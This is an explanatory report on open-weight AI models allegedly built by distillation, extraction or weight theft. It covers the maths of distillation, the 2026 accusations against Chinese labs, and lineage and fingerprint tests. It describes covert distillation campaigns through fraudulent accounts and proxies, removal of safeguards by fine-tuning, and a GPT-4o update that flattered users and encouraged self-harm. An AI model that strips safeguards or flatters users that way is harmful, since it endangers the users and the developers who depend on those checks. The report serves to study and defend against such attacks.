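# Open-weight release of AI models built by extraction, distillation or theft

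## What open weights, distillation, extraction and weight theft are

Open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Rivals and governments accuse some companies that release open weights of building their models from another developer's model, usually by training on its answers without permission. Leaked or stolen weights have also reached the public. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), in early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described campaigns by Chinese firms to train on their models' answers. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the US government's version of the accusation as groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

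### Weights, paid access and open release

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every option in its vocabulary and picks one. The weights are the numbers the model uses to compute these probabilities. For a leading model, they fill a file of several terabytes, according to Toner, who heads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also change it by training it further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning.

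Most commercial developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, a paid interface that takes in a customer's text and returns the model's response. Customers never get a copy of the weights. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also use training and filters, known as safeguards, to stop the model from helping with serious harm.

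Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the model now runs on other people's machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it kept on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which makes it harder to find, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a corrected version also helps only if the people running the old one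 choose to switch.

Developers also have little power to keep safeguards in place after release. Anyone running the model can switch off an external filter. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model, so defences can only make removal more laborious. They count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Open weights also have uses that paid access cannot match, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier.

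### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone runs the teacher on a set of prompts and records its outputs. The student then processes the same prompts. A formula called the loss measures how much its output differs from the teacher's, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. This repeats over many thousands or millions of examples.

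The classic version of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow network (the teacher) to a small, fast one (the student). They observed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student that learns these ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises.

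Because such probabilities are often close to zero, they barely affect training unless something enlarges them. Hinton and colleagues used a *temperature*, *T*. A network first gives each option *i* a raw score *z*, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary output. A higher *T* flattens the distribution and brings the unlikely options into view. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to *T* = 1 afterwards. Where the correct answer *y* is known, a second term rewards the student for giving it. In the notation now common, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses, the whole loss is

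$$L = \alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, \log q_y^{(1)}$$

where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the student's, the superscript for the temperature, and α for the weight on copying the teacher as against getting the answer right. The sum is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The factor *T*² is there because a higher temperature weakens the training signal from the first term by roughly that amount.

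A three-word vocabulary is enough to show how distillation works. In this example, the prompt is "The cat sat on the", and the possible next words are *mat*, *sofa* and *moon*. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0. The student's are 2, 0 and 0, so it already gives *mat* the highest probability but gives *sofa* and *moon* equal probabilities.

| Next word | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student, *T* = 2 | Effect of matching the teacher |
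|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.576 | score rises |
| sofa | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.212 | score rises a little |
| moon | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.212 | score falls |

At *T* = 2 the sum in the first term is 0.0538. With α = 0.9 that term contributes 0.9 × 4 × 0.0538, or 0.194. The student's ordinary probability for *mat* is 0.787, so the second term contributes 0.1 × 0.240, or 0.024, and the total loss is 0.218. One training step on the first term raises the student's probability for *sofa* and lowers it for *moon*, although neither is the right answer, so the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities which wrong answers are nearly right.

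Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. After they corrected one bias in the small network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

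### Distillation from text alone

Nobody outside the company can apply this loss to a commercial model such as GPT-5 or Claude, because the API does not hand over the probabilities. What the customer gets is finished text. The usual method, which goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, is to collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student on them as if they were correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, write the loss as

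$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\big[\log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is the average, over prompts *x* and the teacher's answers *y*, of how improbable the student found each answer.

In the three-word example, the teacher replies *mat*. The loss is −log 0.787, or 0.240, and the training step raises *mat* and lowers *sofa* and *moon* equally, so the student gets no information that *sofa* is more likely than *moon*. Repeated requests recover that information. A thousand would return *mat* about 867 times, *sofa* 117 times and *moon* 16 times, and a student trained on all of them would drift towards the teacher's actual probabilities. Kim and Rush make the same point more generally, since their ideal loss equals the average loss over answers drawn at random from the teacher.

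They found that far less was enough. In machine translation, they kept only one high-probability translation per sentence. For German and English, the translation found by a simple search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, but their best student still ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

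A student model trained only to imitate good answers never learns which of its own habits to drop. Chen and colleagues address this by pairing each of the teacher's answers with the student's own earlier attempt and training the student to prefer the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small students, their method equalled or beat the best existing alternatives in 15 of 16 comparisons, using only the teacher's text output. Another refinement is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a recent way to improve a student's reasoning, which explains why developers guard their models' traces.

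### Extraction of parameters and theft of weights

"Extraction" is sometimes used loosely to mean distillation, as when Anthropic writes of rivals extracting Claude's capabilities. In the strict sense, it means recovering some of a model's actual parameters by querying it, using algebra rather than imitation. A language model's final step multiplies an internal vector *h* by a weight matrix *W* and adds a constant *b* to get one logit per vocabulary word (notation from Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). The vocabulary may run to a hundred thousand words while *h* holds only a few thousand numbers, so every set of logits the model can produce lies in a comparatively small space. Someone who collects enough of these sets can work out the length of *h*, and *W* itself up to an unknown change of coordinates. The calculation requires the logits, or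 probabilities from which to rebuild them, and it recovers only one layer out of many, which is not enough to run the model.

Weight theft means copying a model's weight files without permission, whether an intruder takes them or an insider leaks them. The thief gets the whole model and avoids what Toner describes as months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. A distilled student is a new model with its own weights, often of a different size and design. Toner tells the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale; it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the training process, but the developer must still carry out the rest. An accuser who says that a rival "stole our model" may mean either weight theft or distillation, which differ in what the rival gained and what traces it would have left.

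### When distillation is routine

Distillation has legitimate uses, so proof that a company used it does not prove wrongdoing. Developers routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models for research, which companies largely accept so long as the result does not compete with them. A licence can also allow one company to train on another's outputs. Neither side of the current dispute objects to the technique itself. In an advisory quoted in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), the US National Security Agency and two other agencies call it "legitimate and useful" but accuse China-based companies of malicious use on an industrial scale. The Chinese ministry calls it neutral and common among developers everywhere, including American ones.

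Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher model's owner has not permitted. Accusers reserve the terms "illicit" and "adversarial" for distillation that is covert and large-scale. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs. Anthropic says much of this traffic passes through proxy services, which resell access to a model through accounts that hide the customer's identity.

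### Five routes from a taking to a public model

In this report, "the taking" means unauthorised distillation, extraction or weight theft, whichever the accuser alleges. The taker is whoever did it, the original developer is the one whose model they took from, and the releasing developer publishes the weights. The taker and the releasing developer may be different parties, because a taking can lead to a public model in several ways.

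1. The taker publishes stolen weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted an internal model of the French developer Mistral, which Xu and colleagues trace to an employee of a partner company, and Meta's LLaMA had leaked as a file-sharing download ten months earlier, as Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) records.
2. The taker trains a student on the original model's answers and publishes the student. OpenAI accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of wide-scale distillation in September 2026, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.
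3. A lab buys transcripts of other people's conversations with the model from a reseller, trains on them and publishes the result. Anthropic says some Chinese labs have made such purchases, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage.
4. A developer trains on text from the web that already contains another model's outputs. It has sent that model no queries and may not know the outputs are there.
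5. Someone downloads a published student, builds on it and publishes the new version. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, finds prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models.

Evidence about the trade in transcripts is thin. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers that serves China, and resellers can easily log the prompts, code and answers that pass through them. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that a leading account of the market rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. If the trade is as large as alleged, a lab could train on millions of answers from a rival's model without opening an account with the rival, and the rival's records would not show the lab's name.

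### Two questions

Any such case raises the questions of how the developer obtained the model and whether it should have published the weights. Evidence on the first question comes from account records, contracts and lineage tests, which are statistical tests of whether one model derives from another. The second question would arise even if the developer had built everything itself. The answer depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it, and the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

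Anthropic links the two questions, arguing that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that publishing them multiplies the danger. That may well be true of a particular model, and testers can check. But Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and the findings of Casper and colleagues suggest that a determined user can also remove the safeguards from an honestly built open-weight model. Answering one question does not settle the other, since all four combinations can occur. Permission can also be a matter of degree, as when a developer's web data happens to include a rival's outputs.

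| | Publication was sound | Publication was unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Obtained with permission** | A developer distils its own large model into a small one, finds that it adds little to what is already free to download, and publishes it. | A developer trains a model entirely by itself, sees in testing that it gives substantial new help with cyberattacks, and publishes it anyway. |
| **Obtained without permission** | A lab trains a student on a rival's answers in breach of contract and publishes a model no more dangerous than many already available. | A thief posts the weights of a model that its owner had kept closed because of what it could do. |

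## Establishing that outputs or weights were taken

The main accusations of 2026 concern outputs rather than weights. Most evidence of unauthorised distillation comes from the original developer's records. Every request to a paid model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can log the prompt, reply, time, network address, account and payment details. Weight theft leaves traces in the records of who opened or copied the files, and the developer can compare a leaked file directly with the original.

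### From traffic to a name

A developer that accuses a named company has to show that someone is collecting training data, that the same operator runs the accounts involved, and that this operator works for the company.

Anthropic looks for a high volume of requests together with repetition and a narrow focus. Volume alone is weak evidence, since a large business with a customer-service tool may also send millions of requests. In Anthropic's example, one prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all exercising the same ability, look like someone assembling a training set. Which ability is targeted also matters. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out multi-step tasks), where a rival would have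 most to gain.

Researchers who benchmark a model send repetitive prompts on narrow subjects, as distillers do. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that developers could mistake these researchers, or a heavy business user, for distillers, and could also miss real distillers. The US agencies it discusses want developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, so a legitimate user who is misidentified could get worse answers without knowing it.

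Comparing accounts can provide evidence that they share an operator. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek because they sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, as if someone were spreading one workload across them. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists further signs that the agencies suggest, including one account logging in from many network addresses, use around the clock, and new accounts that reach their limits immediately.

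Comparing accounts is necessary because each may look ordinary by itself. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes more than 400,000 requests from the phone maker Xiaomi, spread over more than 1,500 accounts and 20 days. That averages about 13 requests per account per day, which a single programmer could easily send.

Even so, the common operator may be a proxy service, whose traffic also has shared payments and coordinated timing, and finding a proxy network does not identify its customers. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that these services are paid per request and so have an incentive to carry as much distillation as they can.

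Anthropic identifies the company behind a campaign mainly through request metadata, the information attached to a request besides its text. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the lab this way, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, another Chinese developer, Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. It detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic adds that in some cases unnamed industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

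A match to a named employee is the strongest of these links, but outsiders can't verify it because Anthropic published neither the metadata nor an explanation of which details matched. An employee could also have acted without instructions, though this is much less plausible for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges than for a small experiment.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's February 2026 report described more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It gave no dates for the campaigns, so nobody can turn these totals into rates.

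The September report covers seven labs: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models), Xiaomi, MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. It gives totals for five of the labs, for periods ranging from two weeks to three months. The table shows each total divided by the number of days in its period, counting "between May and July" as all three months.

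| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July (92 days) | 1,640,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July (92 days) | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot sent nearly twice as much traffic as DeepSeek in total, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February figure in a little over four hours.

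The averages also have a weakness, since a short period may capture a burst. Anthropic says over 3 million of Zhipu's exchanges took place in ten days of June. If those ten days fall within the 17-day period, Zhipu averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day during the ten and roughly 60,000 a day during the other seven. At its two-week rate, DeepSeek would have made nearly 80 million exchanges in three months, a total Anthropic has not alleged.

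Exchanges also don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to grade other models' answers, filter data and tidy up text it had already collected. A single coding task can take dozens of exchanges, and a lab may throw away much of what it collects. The counts measure how heavily a lab used Claude, but they don't give a firm figure for how much Claude text ended up in a training set.

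The September total for Alibaba overlaps with an earlier one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 fake accounts to operators linked to Alibaba. The letter covered the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. The September total covers 1 May to 31 July, so the two periods share 36 days.

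Both figures can be right if traffic grew after the letter. If the 28.8 million exchanges were spread evenly, about 23 million of them fell in May and early June. That leaves 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or 2.3 million a day. A different distribution of the earlier traffic would put the average anywhere from 2.2 to 2.7 million. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so Alibaba would have had to stay close to its peak for eight weeks.

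Anthropic may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June. It says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Investigators could have recognised some of those accounts late. The September report does not explain how its total relates to the one in June, or how its account numbers relate to the earlier 25,000. It does say that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic's totals depend on how accurately it matched requests to labs.

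### Relayed customers and bought transcripts

Some of the traffic in the September report originated with the labs' users. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to selected users who reached its models through coding tools. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi instead saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, with no sign that it passed Claude's answers back to the users.

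Relaying customers' requests makes distillation harder to detect. A relayed request comes from a real person with a real task, so it may lack the repetition or narrow focus that Anthropic looks for. The text of a request can also mislead investigators about who sent it. Anthropic says the requests DeepSeek forwarded included some from a computer technician handling a Russian government agency's data, including working passwords for a government database. Anyone reading those prompts without the account information would have taken the sender for a Russian official or contractor. The customers probably did not know that their data was being sent to an American company.

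A lab might forward requests to another developer's model without distilling it, either to save its own computing power or to pass off a better model's answers as its own. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but does not say how many. It also does not say how it learned what Kimi's users saw. An original developer could check for forwarding by sending a distinctive question to the suspected service and looking for the same question in its own records, but Anthropic does not mention such a test.

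Purchased transcripts are even harder to trace, because the original developer never deals with the buyer. Anthropic says SenseTime's training material included Claude conversations bought from data vendors. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, and those companies logged and sold them.

How Anthropic found out about the purchase can only be inferred, but it may have been through SenseTime's own use of Claude. Anthropic reports that SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anyone who asks Claude for help with such software sends Anthropic some of the code, and perhaps the plans behind it. If Anthropic learned about the transcripts this way, its evidence came from SenseTime's own engineers and shows purpose better than any pattern of traffic could.

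The case against MiniMax's own proxy service is more circumstantial. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up the service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, and that the service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations. The concealment is suspicious, but the choice of models is weaker evidence, because any reseller would find customers for Claude in a country where it is not sold.

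These cases add named buyers and sellers to a market that earlier reporting had described mostly from interviews. But they come from one accuser, and SenseTime is the only lab that Anthropic specifically identifies as a purchaser in the September report. Anthropic also says several labs obtained Claude's reasoning traces despite protections meant to withhold them.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

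OpenAI's evidence comes from its own servers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in a letter to the House Select Committee on China. Mahmood, a witness before the same committee, dates the letter to 12 February 2026. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes OpenAI as saying it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reaching its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared, a year before Anthropic published anything on it.

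OpenAI's account supports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek staff used disguised access, because the two companies reached similar conclusions from separate records. But both companies compete with DeepSeek, and the quoted passages do not explain how OpenAI attributed the accounts or learned about the code.

Google's own records confirm that people try to distil commercial models through paid access, but they do not identify who was behind the traffic to Claude. Google Cloud describes distillation as one of five kinds of misuse that its threat analysts track, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that Google saw such attempts increase over the previous year. Lawfare cites an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, less than a hundredth of the traffic in Anthropic's February report. In Lawfare's summary, Google does not name a company behind the attack.

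The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). WaterISAC, a security information service for American water utilities, lists it as AA26-251A. The agencies say that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

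Part of the advisory repeats what Anthropic had already published. The agencies cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had announced in February. (Paganini attributes the switch to Moonshot, apparently by mistake.) CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists abilities that the agencies say Moonshot was after, including agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision, all of which appear in Anthropic's February list. SecureWorld notes that the agencies also draw on "industry disclosures" for the size of the proxy networks. On these points, the advisory shows that the government found Anthropic credible, but it should not count as a second observation.

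Other parts must have another source. The agencies specify which versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok each company used, and Anthropic could not have learned this from its own customers' traffic alone. They accuse StepFun, which is absent from Anthropic's reports, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They also say that Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the White House had already alleged, while Anthropic's case study of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable. These details could come from the other US developers, intelligence work or both, but the press accounts don't show which.

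The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

The most clearly separate evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Its evidence comes largely from people describing their own work. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training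 material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents.

A published paper is better evidence of use than a log, because its authors name both the teacher and the student. But these papers describe a different activity from the one Anthropic alleges. The Shanghai project used only thousands of answers, and the examples involve OpenAI's models, not Claude. The researchers also named their teachers openly instead of concealing them, though naming a teacher does not show whether they had permission to use it. The papers establish that training on American models' outputs is common in Chinese research and industry, and that Alibaba's staff have done it, but not that Alibaba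 ran 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.

The review also found that government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distil American models specifically. An earlier Reuters review, from July 2026, looked at more than 80 papers and patents. MyJoyOnline, which carried it, notes that some of the material came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* covers much the same material, including published work on making distillation harder to detect. The July review and Jamestown's study therefore overlap and don't count as two separate findings.

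### The replies from China

China's government has rejected the accusations as a whole. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called them "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry said they lacked a legal basis and accused Washington of trying to suppress competition (Chen and Li). Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

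China's commerce ministry also countered in July 2026 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Even if that is true, it does not show whether the Chinese companies did what the Americans allege.

China's position seems to have been less absolute in private. Reuters reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. The Chinese regulator did not respond to questions about the meeting.

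The accused companies have mostly not commented in press coverage. According to The Next Web, none of the six named in the advisory answered requests for comment. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not respond about the research papers. A company may have legal or political reasons to say nothing, so silence is not an admission. But Anthropic's specific claims, such as those about the account pools and the staff profiles, have not been specifically answered. A lab that wanted to contest them could say which accounts its employees held, or explain what the traffic was for.

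### From the logs to a released model

Even if Anthropic has counted correctly and named the right companies, it knows only that Claude's answers left its servers. Before those answers can affect a published model, someone has to save them, choose which to keep, train on them, and release the resulting model. All of this happens on computers that Anthropic cannot see.

Anthropic nevertheless says that Alibaba used its transcripts to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not publish its basis for linking them to those three models. It may have good evidence, because it says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop internal software for building models, and such requests could mention the model under development. But these prompts would show only what the engineers intended. They might have changed the plan, dropped the data after a poor result or used it in a model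 that Alibaba never released.

Timing can strengthen, weaken or rule out a link between extraction and a released model. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic watched the traffic while the new model was still in training and then saw it released, which makes a connection plausible. According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and its targets included Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models was available. Their outputs could have gone only into later versions, so an investigator has to establish which versions the agencies mean.

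Absence from the logs doesn't clear a company either, because a lab that bought its transcripts may not appear in them. To connect specific outputs to a specific release, an investigator needs either the releasing developer's training records or evidence from the released model itself, which lineage tests are meant to provide.

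## Testing whether a released model descends from another

Once a developer publishes the weights of a suspect model, outsiders no longer depend on the accuser's records. They can download the model, inspect its parameters and calculate the exact probability it assigns to any piece of text. This evidence can establish more when the weights were copied, because large parts of the original remain in the file. If the model was distilled, investigators have to look for similarities in behaviour, which can have innocent causes.

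### Copied and fine-tuned weights

The strongest evidence is an identical file. An investigator runs both weight files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 64-character string. If the strings match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, and two separate training runs would never produce the same billions of numbers. The original developer can publish the string without publishing the weights. The investigator also needs dates, because a match does not show which file came first. Changing a single weight or saving the model in another format produces a different string, so a mismatch shows very little about whether one model descends from the other.

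The next step is to compare the two models' weights position by position. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy stays close to its source. Models that started from different random weights don't match in this way. A copier can hide the match by reordering the model's internal units and rewiring the connections accordingly, which moves the weights to new positions without changing the model's answers.

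Model fingerprints, signatures that identify a model, are meant to survive such changes. The HuRef method computes a fingerprint from combinations of weights that stay the same under reshuffling. PDF measures how widely the weights vary within each layer and uses the pattern across layers. REEF compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. All three need the weights of both models, so if the original is a closed model such as Claude, only its developer, or an auditor the developer trusts with the weights, can run them.

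*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on six source models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models tested included versions of these that had been fine-tuned, merged with another model, or quantised (stored with lower-precision weights). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models, HuRef identified 89% to 92% of the derived versions, depending on the source model.

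They also built a test for suspect models that an investigator can only query. The source model and three unrelated public models each calculate the probability of each word in the suspect's answers, and a small trained network uses these probabilities to identify which model the suspect most resembles. The test caught 54% to 100% of derived versions at the same 3% error rate, with the worst results on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the best on versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

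These tests can show a high similarity between two models when neither was copied from the other, because many developers legitimately build on the same open-weight model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) gives an example among models that handle both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers, but both contain the Qwen3-8B language model, and HuRef gave them a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. The paper proposes a fingerprint based on how strongly each layer attends to the image while processing text, which lowered the score for this pair to 0.65. Across the paper's benchmark, the new fingerprint identified 96% of modified copies at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 86% for HuRef. An investigator who finds a high similarity should therefore also compare both models with any public model they might both be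 built on.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model by training it to give a particular odd reply to a secret input. Testing a suspect model then takes only a few queries. However, the developer must plant the fingerprint before the model is taken, and part of the survey by Xu and colleagues covers techniques for removing fingerprints.

A dispute can end quickly when both sets of weights are public. Xu and colleagues cite the Llama3-V team, who in 2024 released a model derived from the open model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model.

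None of these fingerprints helps much with distillation. Huang and colleagues trained 64 student models on the outputs of four teacher models and tried the existing methods on them. The results were close to chance because the students kept the fingerprints of the models they had started from. To identify the teacher, an investigator needs a test for its influence on what the student learned.

### Training models for comparison

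To learn how distilled models behave, Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained "shadow models", some on a teacher's reasoning and some without it. They then checked which group a suspect model resembled.

1. The original developer picks out the questions it believes the suspect's makers sent to its model, and collects the teacher's reasoning for each.
2. The investigator fine-tunes one group of shadow models on that reasoning. A second group, starting from the same base model, learns only from reference answers to the same questions.
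3. For each question, the investigator measures how probable every shadow model finds the teacher's reasoning, and fits a bell curve to the results of each group.
4. The suspect takes the same test. Its score on a question is the logarithm of how much better its result fits the "distilled" curve than the "independent" one, and the total over all the questions is its overall score.
5. The investigator counts how many independent shadow models score at least as high as the suspect.

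If *M* is the number of independent shadow models and *k* the number that match or beat the suspect, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

The p-value estimates how often a model that does not descend from the original would score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 independent shadow models, a suspect that outscores them all has a p-value of 1/51, or 0.0196. If three of them matched its score, the p-value would be 4/51, or 0.078, which most statisticians would not accept as evidence.

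The teacher in the experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspects and shadow models all started from Llama-3.2-3B. With a single question, the test was almost useless because results for the distilled and independent models overlapped heavily. With 500 questions, the two groups separated completely, and the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. The 2% error rate that Chen and Du report is therefore the lowest their number of shadow models could support. An investigator would have to train 999 independent shadow models to support a claim of 0.1%.

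That would be expensive even for a model with 3 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. The investigator also needs to know which questions went into the suspect model's training data and roughly how its developer trained it. Account records may supply the questions, unless the lab bought its transcripts from a reseller.

The comparison group is also a problem, because the independent shadow models were not trained on anyone's step-by-step reasoning. A real developer may have trained a model on reasoning generated by its own model or a third company's. That model might assign unusually high probability to Claude's reasoning without having been trained on it. A fairer test would add shadow models trained on reasoning from models other than Claude.

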